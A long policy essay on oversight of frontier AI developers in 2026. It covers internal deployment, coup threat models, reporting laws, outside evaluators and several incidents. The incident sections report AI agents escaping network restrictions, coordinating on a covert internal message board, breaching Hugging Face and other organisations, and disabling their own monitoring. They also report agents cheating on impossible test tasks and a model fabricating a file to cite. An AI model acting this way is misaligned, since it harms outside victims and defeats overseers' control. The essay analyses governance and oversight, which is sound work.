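Delaying a release for safety also extends how long only insiders can use a model. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI announced on 18 November 2026 that it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring it up to the company's safety standards. OpenAI has also introduced a system, Control Room, that lets staff see the computing jobs models are running inside the company and stop them quickly. A log of those jobs could be very useful to an overseer, but only if someone outside the research teams can read it.

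Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now disagree about whether to release future models at all. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some wanted to keep the most capable models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face supports this, since Axios linked it to unreleased models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

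Keeping a model internal may still be the safer choice. But a safety committee that can only block releases then has nothing to vote on, even though the model may be doing more important work than any product. To avoid this, the committee needs a say in when staff can start relying on a model, as well as when customers can.

### Whether a few insiders could exploit the gap

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, that internal deployment could allow "unconstrained and undetected power accumulation" and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published that April, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought point out that people who seize power have usually needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. They argue that advanced AI could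 do this work instead. They are particularly worried about AI systems that obey only a leader, models with hidden loyalties that testers fail to find, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer uses its best model internally before anyone outside can examine it.
2. The model takes over much of the work of AI research, so each model speeds up the development of the next.
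3. The developer pulls far ahead of its competitors and releases less of what it has.
4. A few people direct the best models, and neither their colleagues nor the government can see what they are doing.
5. Those people use the models to gain political or military power that nobody can take back.

The early internal use is well documented, as the dates for Mythos Preview show, while the automation of research is partly documented. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code, but writing code is only part of research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach its threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. By August it saw signs that its models were improving faster at automated research.

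The rest is conjecture. Nobody has shown that faster research would give one developer a lasting lead while several companies work on similar models and some of their ideas leak. Stix and colleagues expect developers to hold back models for competitive advantage, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because hackers might misuse it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell these motives apart. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that no public evidence shows whether companies use internal models with little scrutiny. The final step requires insiders who want to seize power, models that will help them, and a state that fails to respond. There is no evidence of any such attempt at an AI developer.

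Large companies are also bad at keeping secrets. The former OpenAI engineer regularly read about the company's plans in the press before hearing of them at work, and the fact that two dozen people talked to a reporter suggests that a plot at their company would probably be noticed. But need-to-know rules weaken this protection. If only forty people are briefed on a project, only those forty can notice that something is wrong. Automation weakens it further, because a project that once needed forty engineers might need four, and nobody would have to persuade the models doing the rest of the work to keep quiet unless the developer had trained them to object.

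Stix and colleagues also describe a danger that involves no human plot. A model might secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend, and staff might put it to work on AI research without knowing about those goals. This could happen at an honest company, and its overseers could be misinformed because the people briefing them would be mistaken.

Their remedies include a system card before internal use begins, an Internal Deployment Team to monitor that use, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about it. They also recommend sharing information about capabilities and safety tests with cleared staff and government agencies, and limiting access to powerful models according to need, perhaps with security clearances. Limiting access would help prevent theft, but by itself it would worsen the problem of the few insiders, because fewer people could raise an alarm.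 The overseeing board could make up for this only if its members are entitled to access and do not depend on the people they supervise for their seats.

The case for better oversight of internal models holds even if no one attempts a coup. An executive who wants to keep to a schedule has an ordinary motive to play down a bad result, and she can do so for longer before anyone outside can contradict her if the model is only deployed internally.

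### What the law requires developers to report

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York passed the RAISE Act that December, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers can follow a code of practice to comply with it. The table compares what these rules require for internal models, based mainly on how Kwon and Casper interpreted them in January 2026.

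| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code of practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Large developers of the most capable models | The same, if they develop, deploy or operate such models in New York; they must also register | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, if they have signed the code |
| What they report | Confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; serious safety incidents | The same | A high-level safety framework; serious incidents; a detailed report on each model placed on the market |
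| When | Summaries every quarter; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Summaries every quarter; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Incidents at any stage of a model's life; the detailed report when the model reaches the market, with updates after material changes |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
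| Who checks it | Nobody independent | Nobody independent | The AI Office can request more documents, but relies mostly on developers' own accounts |

The American laws deal with internal use more explicitly. A developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also review its assessments when it decides to release a model or to use one "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a model can go from a few researchers' experiments to routine use across the company without anyone making a decision that would clearly trigger the review.

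Both laws require summaries but not the tests behind them. A state official therefore depends on what the developer chooses to include, as a director does with a selective briefing. She might have little chance of finding an omission, because she has no staff inside the company and no independent test to compare with the summary. However, SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, which gives her another possible source of information.

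The quarterly schedule is slow for a model that staff have just started using. If the quarters follow the calendar, California would have received a summary covering Mythos Preview no earlier than 31 March 2026. By then staff had been using it for 35 days, and Anthropic published its system card a week later. The summary would have been much more valuable for Model 2, which had no release date. But a model can change a good deal in three months. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day in February. Each change may be too small to report under the company's own criteria, yet by March the model can do things the January assessment did not cover.

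European law is less clear about whether it covers internal models. Kwon and Casper argue that it often does, because a recital in the AI Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the developer's own use. In the same paper, they also write that regulators mainly receive the high-level framework for internal-only models, since the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. These claims seem to conflict, because if the recital covers a model that engineers have built into their own tools, the developer would seem to owe a detailed report on it too. The question matters most for companies that do their internal work in the United States, because the Act's rule on internal use concerns systems put into service in the EU.

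### The circular problem

Kwon and Casper's most important objection is that regulators need some information about an internal model before they can demand more. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then requires the company to disclose facts about it. But the company holds the facts that would show whether the law covers an internal model, such as how much computing power it used to train the model and what the model can do.

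The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than California or New York will receive. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and the penalty for failing to cooperate is a ban on releasing the model outside the company. A developer could use a powerful model internally for years without the department finding out.

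The objection is weaker against SB 53 than it first appears, because Californian officials know without a registry that OpenAI and Anthropic exist, and they receive the quarterly summaries without having to request them. New York's registration rule should help with less famous companies. But officials still cannot independently learn which models a company is using, or since when. In Pozen's terms, a summary that mentions a model turns a deep secret into a shallow one, so officials at least know what to ask about. If the summary omits the model, the secret stays deep, and officials who take the summary as complete may be worse off than if they had received none.

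The European incident rules have a similar limit. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it involves an unreleased model, but an official who first learns of the model from that report does so after something has gone wrong. The "AI Kill Switch Act", which members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Lieu's office. This would help enforce a decision to restrict a model, but officials would still need another way to learn that a decision is needed.

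Governments have sometimes learned more by asking informally. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and OpenAI had already told the White House what the model could do, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman told staff that this was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model" for releases, but the company planned a limited rollout. Anthropic had recently withdrawn two models over a Commerce Department directive, so OpenAI had reason to take the request seriously. The White House had little specific legal authority over model releases, but it had more real power than the states' regulators because it knew the facts in time. The arrangement depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a company could be less forthcoming about a model it did not plan to release.

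Regulators in other industries avoid this circular problem by requiring disclosure before an activity starts. Drug companies, for example, must submit the plan for a clinical trial before they run it. American nuclear regulators also have inspectors on site. AI developers could similarly be required to notify a regulator whenever they start using a model above a certain size internally, giving the date and the same kind of test register that would help a board. A developer could still misstate the facts or split a model into versions that each fall below the size limit, and catching that would take an inspector or an employee willing to speak up.

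Directors can act without waiting for such a law. SB 53 requires the companies it covers to summarise their internal risk assessments every quarter, so a director of one of these companies can ask specifically for the latest summary, the assessments behind it and the date on which staff first used each model. If the company is incorporated in Delaware and an executive refuses, she can go to court for the records.

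## The 2026 AI agent incidents: who knew, and when others were told

Even a director entitled to see every record can learn only what staff have noticed, written down and recognised as important. In 2026 several developers discovered that their AI agents (models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks on their own) had entered other organisations' computer systems without anyone telling them to. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI employees had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier, but the leaders who handled such incidents had not heard about one of the most important signs.

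The table gives up to four dates for each incident, all in 2026. A dash means the company statements and news reports used for the table give no date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When its board or safety committee heard | When victims, governments or the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs from late May | By 24 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
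| OpenAI and a German wiki | – | Reportedly months before September | – | The public on 4 September, from outside researchers |
| OpenAI and the Australian government | – | – | – | A second case in the week of 28 September |
| Anthropic and three organisations | April onwards | – | – | The public on 30 July |
| Google | – | – | – | The public by early October |

The board column contains only one date. On 24 July, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the Hugging Face incident with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune (2026). The committee therefore knew by then, but it might have heard four days earlier, or in May. This date is not enough to conclude that executives withheld the news from the committee or that they informed it promptly.

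Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Without a discovery date, readers can't tell whether Anthropic was slow to detect the breaches or slow to tell anyone about them. A New York Times article republished by DT Next reports that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. This suggests late detection, but doesn't show how long each company waited to tell others once it knew.

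OpenAI has also alerted more than 100 outside organisations to unwanted activity by its agents, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. In one of these cases, the agents had targeted the Australian government for the second time. Unless an alert gives the date OpenAI discovered the activity, the recipient can't tell whether OpenAI has known about it for a day or for several months.

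### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had meant to prevent many of its agents from accessing the internet or communicating with one another during training and testing. By 26 May some had got around both restrictions. An internal team noticed at about that time, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and saw that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

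The agents used the software store so heavily that it went down on 4 July. When staff investigated the next day, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the store offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again and had a new message board.

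Two groups of employees had seen agents communicating, one in May and one in June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, neither the existence of the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders repaired a compromised piece of software. If they had known that agents had been sharing discoveries for weeks, they would have had a good reason to keep the tests switched off until they understood why.

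This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA, and nothing in the chronology suggests that anyone hid the message board from those leaders. But OpenAI wrote the chronology, and a company would rather admit to poor communication than to concealment. The outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, cannot determine whether anyone concealed the board, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Those dates exclude the sighting in May and the decision of 27 June.

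### How OpenAI made the connection

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. A committee of part-time directors could hardly have met in that time, so its only real chance to prevent the intrusion was in the preceding weeks.

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It went to law enforcement and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. (A summary of OpenAI's August conference presentation by Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this contact on 16 July.)

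On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led the company to investigate. The next day its staff found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the attack, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public on 21 July.

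Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, counts the ten days from roughly the start of the intrusion. The count is right, but for most of that time OpenAI seems not to have known that it had anything to tell. Its enquiry as a customer is fairly good evidence that at least the employees who made it didn't know. Once OpenAI found the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. The delay between 11 and 20 July therefore seems to have been caused by late detection.

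The longer delay, from late May, looks like failed escalation. The technical report concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, uses "should have" instead. This is a stronger admission, because it means staff made a mistake given what they knew, rather than just missing an opportunity.

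It took even longer for the public to learn that agents had also used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May. OpenAI described this activity in August, three months later, and says it has no evidence of a connection to the July intrusion. According to The Financial Express, Reuters reported in September, citing two researchers, that agents had targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May. OpenAI's account does not establish that the team that noticed the internet access in May also knew about the account use, so the delay could have come from late detection, failed escalation or both.

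### Who would hear sooner under the new rules

OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI based the estimate on a monitor it had improved with hindsight. Another alert alone might not have helped, because staff received one on 27 June, understood roughly what the agents were doing, and let them continue.

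The change in what staff must do after an alert may therefore matter more. For the most serious alerts, they now have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, much as the board in Aghion and Tirole's model could refuse every project until the executive had ruled out the harmful one.

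OpenAI is also adding a plan for misbehaving models to its incident procedures. The plan covers which events staff must escalate and how, which teams respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. As OpenAI describes it, the plan does not cover when to tell the Safety and Security Committee. The company says its safety governance, which includes the committee, has reviewed its remedies. But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the committee would not have come across it while reviewing a launch.

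Once senior people understood what had happened, they acted firmly, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. The earlier failure to pass on information therefore did more harm, because the people with the power to stop the model were evidently willing to stop it.

### The employees' emails

Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to the Times article in DT Next. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

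Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety and took all security concerns seriously. He said OpenAI had internal channels for reporting them, had slowed some of its AI development, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

The Times saw the messages, which are better evidence than someone's memory of having given a warning. However, the article does not name the executives or quote their answers in full, and it discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI has partly confirmed that the employees had identified a real weakness. Its monitors of models' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding, but were not running on the tests that led to the intrusion.

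If the report is accurate, the employees escalated their concern, and the executives who received it decided that the schedule mattered more. This would be concealment only if those executives then kept the disagreement from directors who were entitled to know about it, and the article does not establish whether they did. The executives might have seen it as an ordinary argument about resources. But a safety committee would want to know that staff had asked for closer monitoring of dangerous tests and that executives had refused to save time. It could not safely rely on the executives who had just refused the request to report it.

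The executives who read the emails had less excuse than the incident leaders for being surprised. They may not have known about the message board, but they knew employees thought the monitoring was inadequate. They could have asked what the monitors did not cover, and the answer would have included the hacking tests.

People outside the company also had trouble getting through. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, told the Times that his team's September report of a serious flaw made no progress in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, all of whom responded. Pusateri said that OpenAI took immediate action on flaws that independent researchers raised. Both statements could be true if OpenAI counts from when a report reaches the right engineer, but a reporting system that depends on personal contacts will miss many warnings.

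### What OpenAI knew and did not publish

The German wiki incident is the clearest case of a developer knowing about an incident and not telling the public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. According to Nolan, it had reportedly known for months.

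Late detection cannot explain a delay of months after the company knew. Part of the delay might be explained if the employees who knew did not tell anyone with the authority to publish. Or someone senior may have decided to keep quiet. To determine what happened, we would need to know who at OpenAI learned of the episode and when.

OpenAI regarded the episode as misalignment (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits) rather than a security incident. Existing legal duties mostly concern breaches and serious harm, and a dormant website full of strange posts does not clearly involve either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* acknowledges that European rules have this gap. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency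 laws passed so far would not cover these events either. OpenAI may therefore have broken no rule by staying silent. But disclosing the wiki could have warned others that OpenAI's agents were using outside websites in ways nobody had intended, and OpenAI had no good security reason to hide it, since anyone could read the posts.

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of misalignment. It had discovered one on 16 April, three on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August, according to the Financial Express. It therefore took between 38 and 153 days to publish each case. OpenAI said that, without a system for reporting such findings, its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it had often waited until it could put several cases in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

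In one of these cases, a model that needed a source for an answer put a file on the internet that it could then cite. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be this case to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to discover the case and another 114 days to publish it. A rule requiring faster publication would have shortened only the second delay.

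In another case discovered on 25 May, models were using the internal software store to exchange messages. This fits the technical report's statement that an internal team saw such activity in late May. OpenAI therefore has a record of finding the message board 41 days before 5 July, when its incident leaders responded to the outage without knowing the board existed.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

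OpenAI released the six cases along with a set of voluntary rules, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a possible case. The company then puts it on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out with their targets:

- If a case needs little further investigation, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
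- If a case needs a minor technical investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If a case is complex, perhaps because OpenAI must notify other organisations or carry out a wider safety review, there is no fixed timetable.

OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the reporting track that has no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). This is sensible in one respect, because publishing details of an intrusion before the victim has secured its systems could help other attackers. But OpenAI would then have no deadline for telling the public about the most serious cases. It could fix this by announcing within a set time that an incident has occurred and giving the details later. It did roughly that in July, when it disclosed its involvement within a day and published the technical report five weeks afterwards.

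The people who decide whether a case is ready all work for OpenAI. Senior safety and alignment leaders determine whether it needs more investigation, and technical staff decide whether to publish. An employee can ask for publication but cannot insist on it. These staff are probably best able to understand a case, and it is better for them to decide than the communications department, but they may also have trained the model or run the test that went wrong. None of the press accounts describes a role for the Safety and Security Committee in the decision.

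The first cases to test the targets came on 3 and 6 October, when coding agents disabled monitoring systems inside OpenAI. Staff detected each case the same day. OpenAI published both on 20 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* gives the same dates for the events.

Counting from the day of detection, OpenAI took 12 business days to publish the first case and ten to publish the second, or one fewer for each if 12 October counts as a holiday. Both cases met the 12-day target but missed the six-day one, so whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on which track it chose for them and which date it counts from. Both were still published much faster than the six September cases, the most recent of which had taken at least 27 business days.

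Outsiders can tell little about the whole framework from two published cases, however, because they cannot see the cases that employees flagged but OpenAI has not published. Dye's argument about missing tests applies here. If outsiders don't know how many cases there are, silence could mean that the agents have behaved well, that an investigation is still going on, or that staff decided against publication. OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by publishing a running count of flagged cases, with the date and track of each, even if it withheld everything else. It could give the Safety and Security Committee the same list with the details.

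If the 12-day target had applied to the message exchange that OpenAI discovered on 25 May, the company would have had to publish the case by 10 June, a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's incident leaders could then have read about the message board on the company website. But someone would first have had to flag the case, and a cautious reviewer might have put it on the slow track.

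Legal deadlines have a similar weakness. The European code of practice gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. The days are counted from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, but in May and June some OpenAI employees knew things that its incident leaders did not. If a company counts as aware only once its leaders are, poor internal reporting gives it more time. Regulators could prevent this by counting the days from when any responsible employee learns of the incident.

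### The official inquiries

Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to The Next Web. Around the beginning of October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued the company an investigative subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, also opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Nolan. Neither the subpoena nor the investigation is a finding of wrongdoing.

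Bonta has a particular reason to ask what OpenAI's directors knew. Under the concessions his office obtained in 2025, the directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety decisions. They could hardly have applied that rule to the message board or the employees' warnings if nobody had told them about either.

Investigators with a subpoena can ask for records that OpenAI does not have to publish. The log of the 27 June alert should show who decided to let the test continue and what they knew about the message board. Messages from the team that noticed it in May should show whether they told anyone, and whether that person understood why it mattered. The committee's papers for May, June and July would show when it first heard about any of this. If neither the message board nor the employees' emails about monitoring appears in the June papers, investigators would need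 to ask whether the executives who prepared them knew about either.

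## Outside evaluators and reporting lines that bypass the chief executive

A safety committee that has to ask executives what they left out of its briefing papers still depends on them for the answer. It would depend on them less if someone else could read the logs, or if employees could report concerns to it directly. OpenAI tested both possibilities in the second half of 2026. It let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face intrusion, promised such evaluators lasting access, and then dismissed the employee who had been the researchers' main technical contact.

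### The August investigation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated the intrusion with help from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back twice to address their questions about the data and the gaps they had pointed out in it.

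OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Most were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed. METR found that it had, because many of the test's tasks were impossible and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. The finding was useful, but this question was also the most likely of the seven to shift some of the blame onto the test.

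Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well it had investigated. METR could therefore explain how about 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face, but not why staff had let the tests continue after the 27 June alert. The review period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later.

METR had asked for more in a proposal it published that same week. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR could not run the internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either, a sensible precaution after the model had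 broken into another company. The scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. This left them open to selective briefing, as a board is when it reads only what management sends it.

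A board could copy the way METR checked whether OpenAI had given it complete records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR objected that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check would not catch a company that had filtered the messages and the transcripts in the same way, and OpenAI supplied both. But filtering both without leaving gaps would take much more effort than leaving out a few transcripts.

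The investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. Sol had also been one of the two models in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. "It was very credulous," Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators.

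OpenAI also had a good deal of control over the published report. METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its access, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. For example, it removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. It also allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than a hundred. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to mark each removal, and METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. This statement is valuable because a reader who trusts METR knows roughly how much is missing.

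METR also disclosed its own incentives. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Those conclusions were critical, which is some evidence that OpenAI influenced what METR could examine more than what it wrote. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms, while METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both descriptions are fair, since no law required OpenAI to give outside investigators access.

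### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and testing the finished product can't reveal those procedures.

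Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was an odd one. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. On 15 October Anthropic announced a second arrangement, with METR.

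The table compares that arrangement with two at OpenAI, drawing on three articles. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* covers the Anthropic arrangement. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers a summer pilot at OpenAI that was separate from the Hugging Face investigation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* covers the most detailed of OpenAI's November agreements.

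| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One from each group, from 21 July to 11 August | Six | Six, for four months |
| What they can see | Internal code and documents | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Code, data, training results and unfinished models, for agreed claims and periods |
| Whom they can question | Some technical staff | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
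| What the company can keep out of print | Sensitive information | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Some of the evidence for Apollo's conclusions |
| What evaluators can say about the gaps | They cannot disclose redactions on their own authority | They can describe removals and say whether they agree | They can explain the conditions and limits of their work |

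In three weeks, the pilot's two evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and a way for its coding agents to escape their security restrictions. OpenAI said that it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The company received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may not have read the full report. If evaluators deliver their findings only to the managers who invited them, those managers can still brief the committee selectively.

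Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge. METR's staff have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. In their first months, they studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the findings in his post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. METR said the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk.

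In Pozen's terms, those findings are now a shallow secret, because the public knows they exist. A director or trustee at Anthropic can ask for the full version by name. The public can do little more than treat METR's conclusion with a little more caution, since outsiders cannot check some of the most important reasons for it.

A more practical objection is that six people are too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that they will receive as many documents as employees do and could spend most of their time keeping up with them. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station at large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams. Evaluators could use the register of tests to decide what to read first.

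OpenAI's November programme, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower and gives each of four organisations a defined task. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will look for signs that models are trying to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal use.

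OpenAI has promised Apollo Research not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but it may still do so for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo will often be unable to tell what the real reason was. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits on its work as an essential part of the agreement. That right gives OpenAI a reason to share more, because Apollo may report a refusal publicly.

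The rule about employees is more worrying. Head Topics reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to bypass her managers would therefore have to let the company know first. OpenAI also has a process for giving assessors statements about what they learn informally, which may work well for ordinary technical questions but does little for a frightened employee.

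Zvi welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but argues that it does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-like access. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a later, weaker promise to the White House. It may still be a first step towards the original commitment. So far, Anthropic has given an evaluator nearly the access an employee has, while OpenAI has given several evaluators access to particular projects.

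### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

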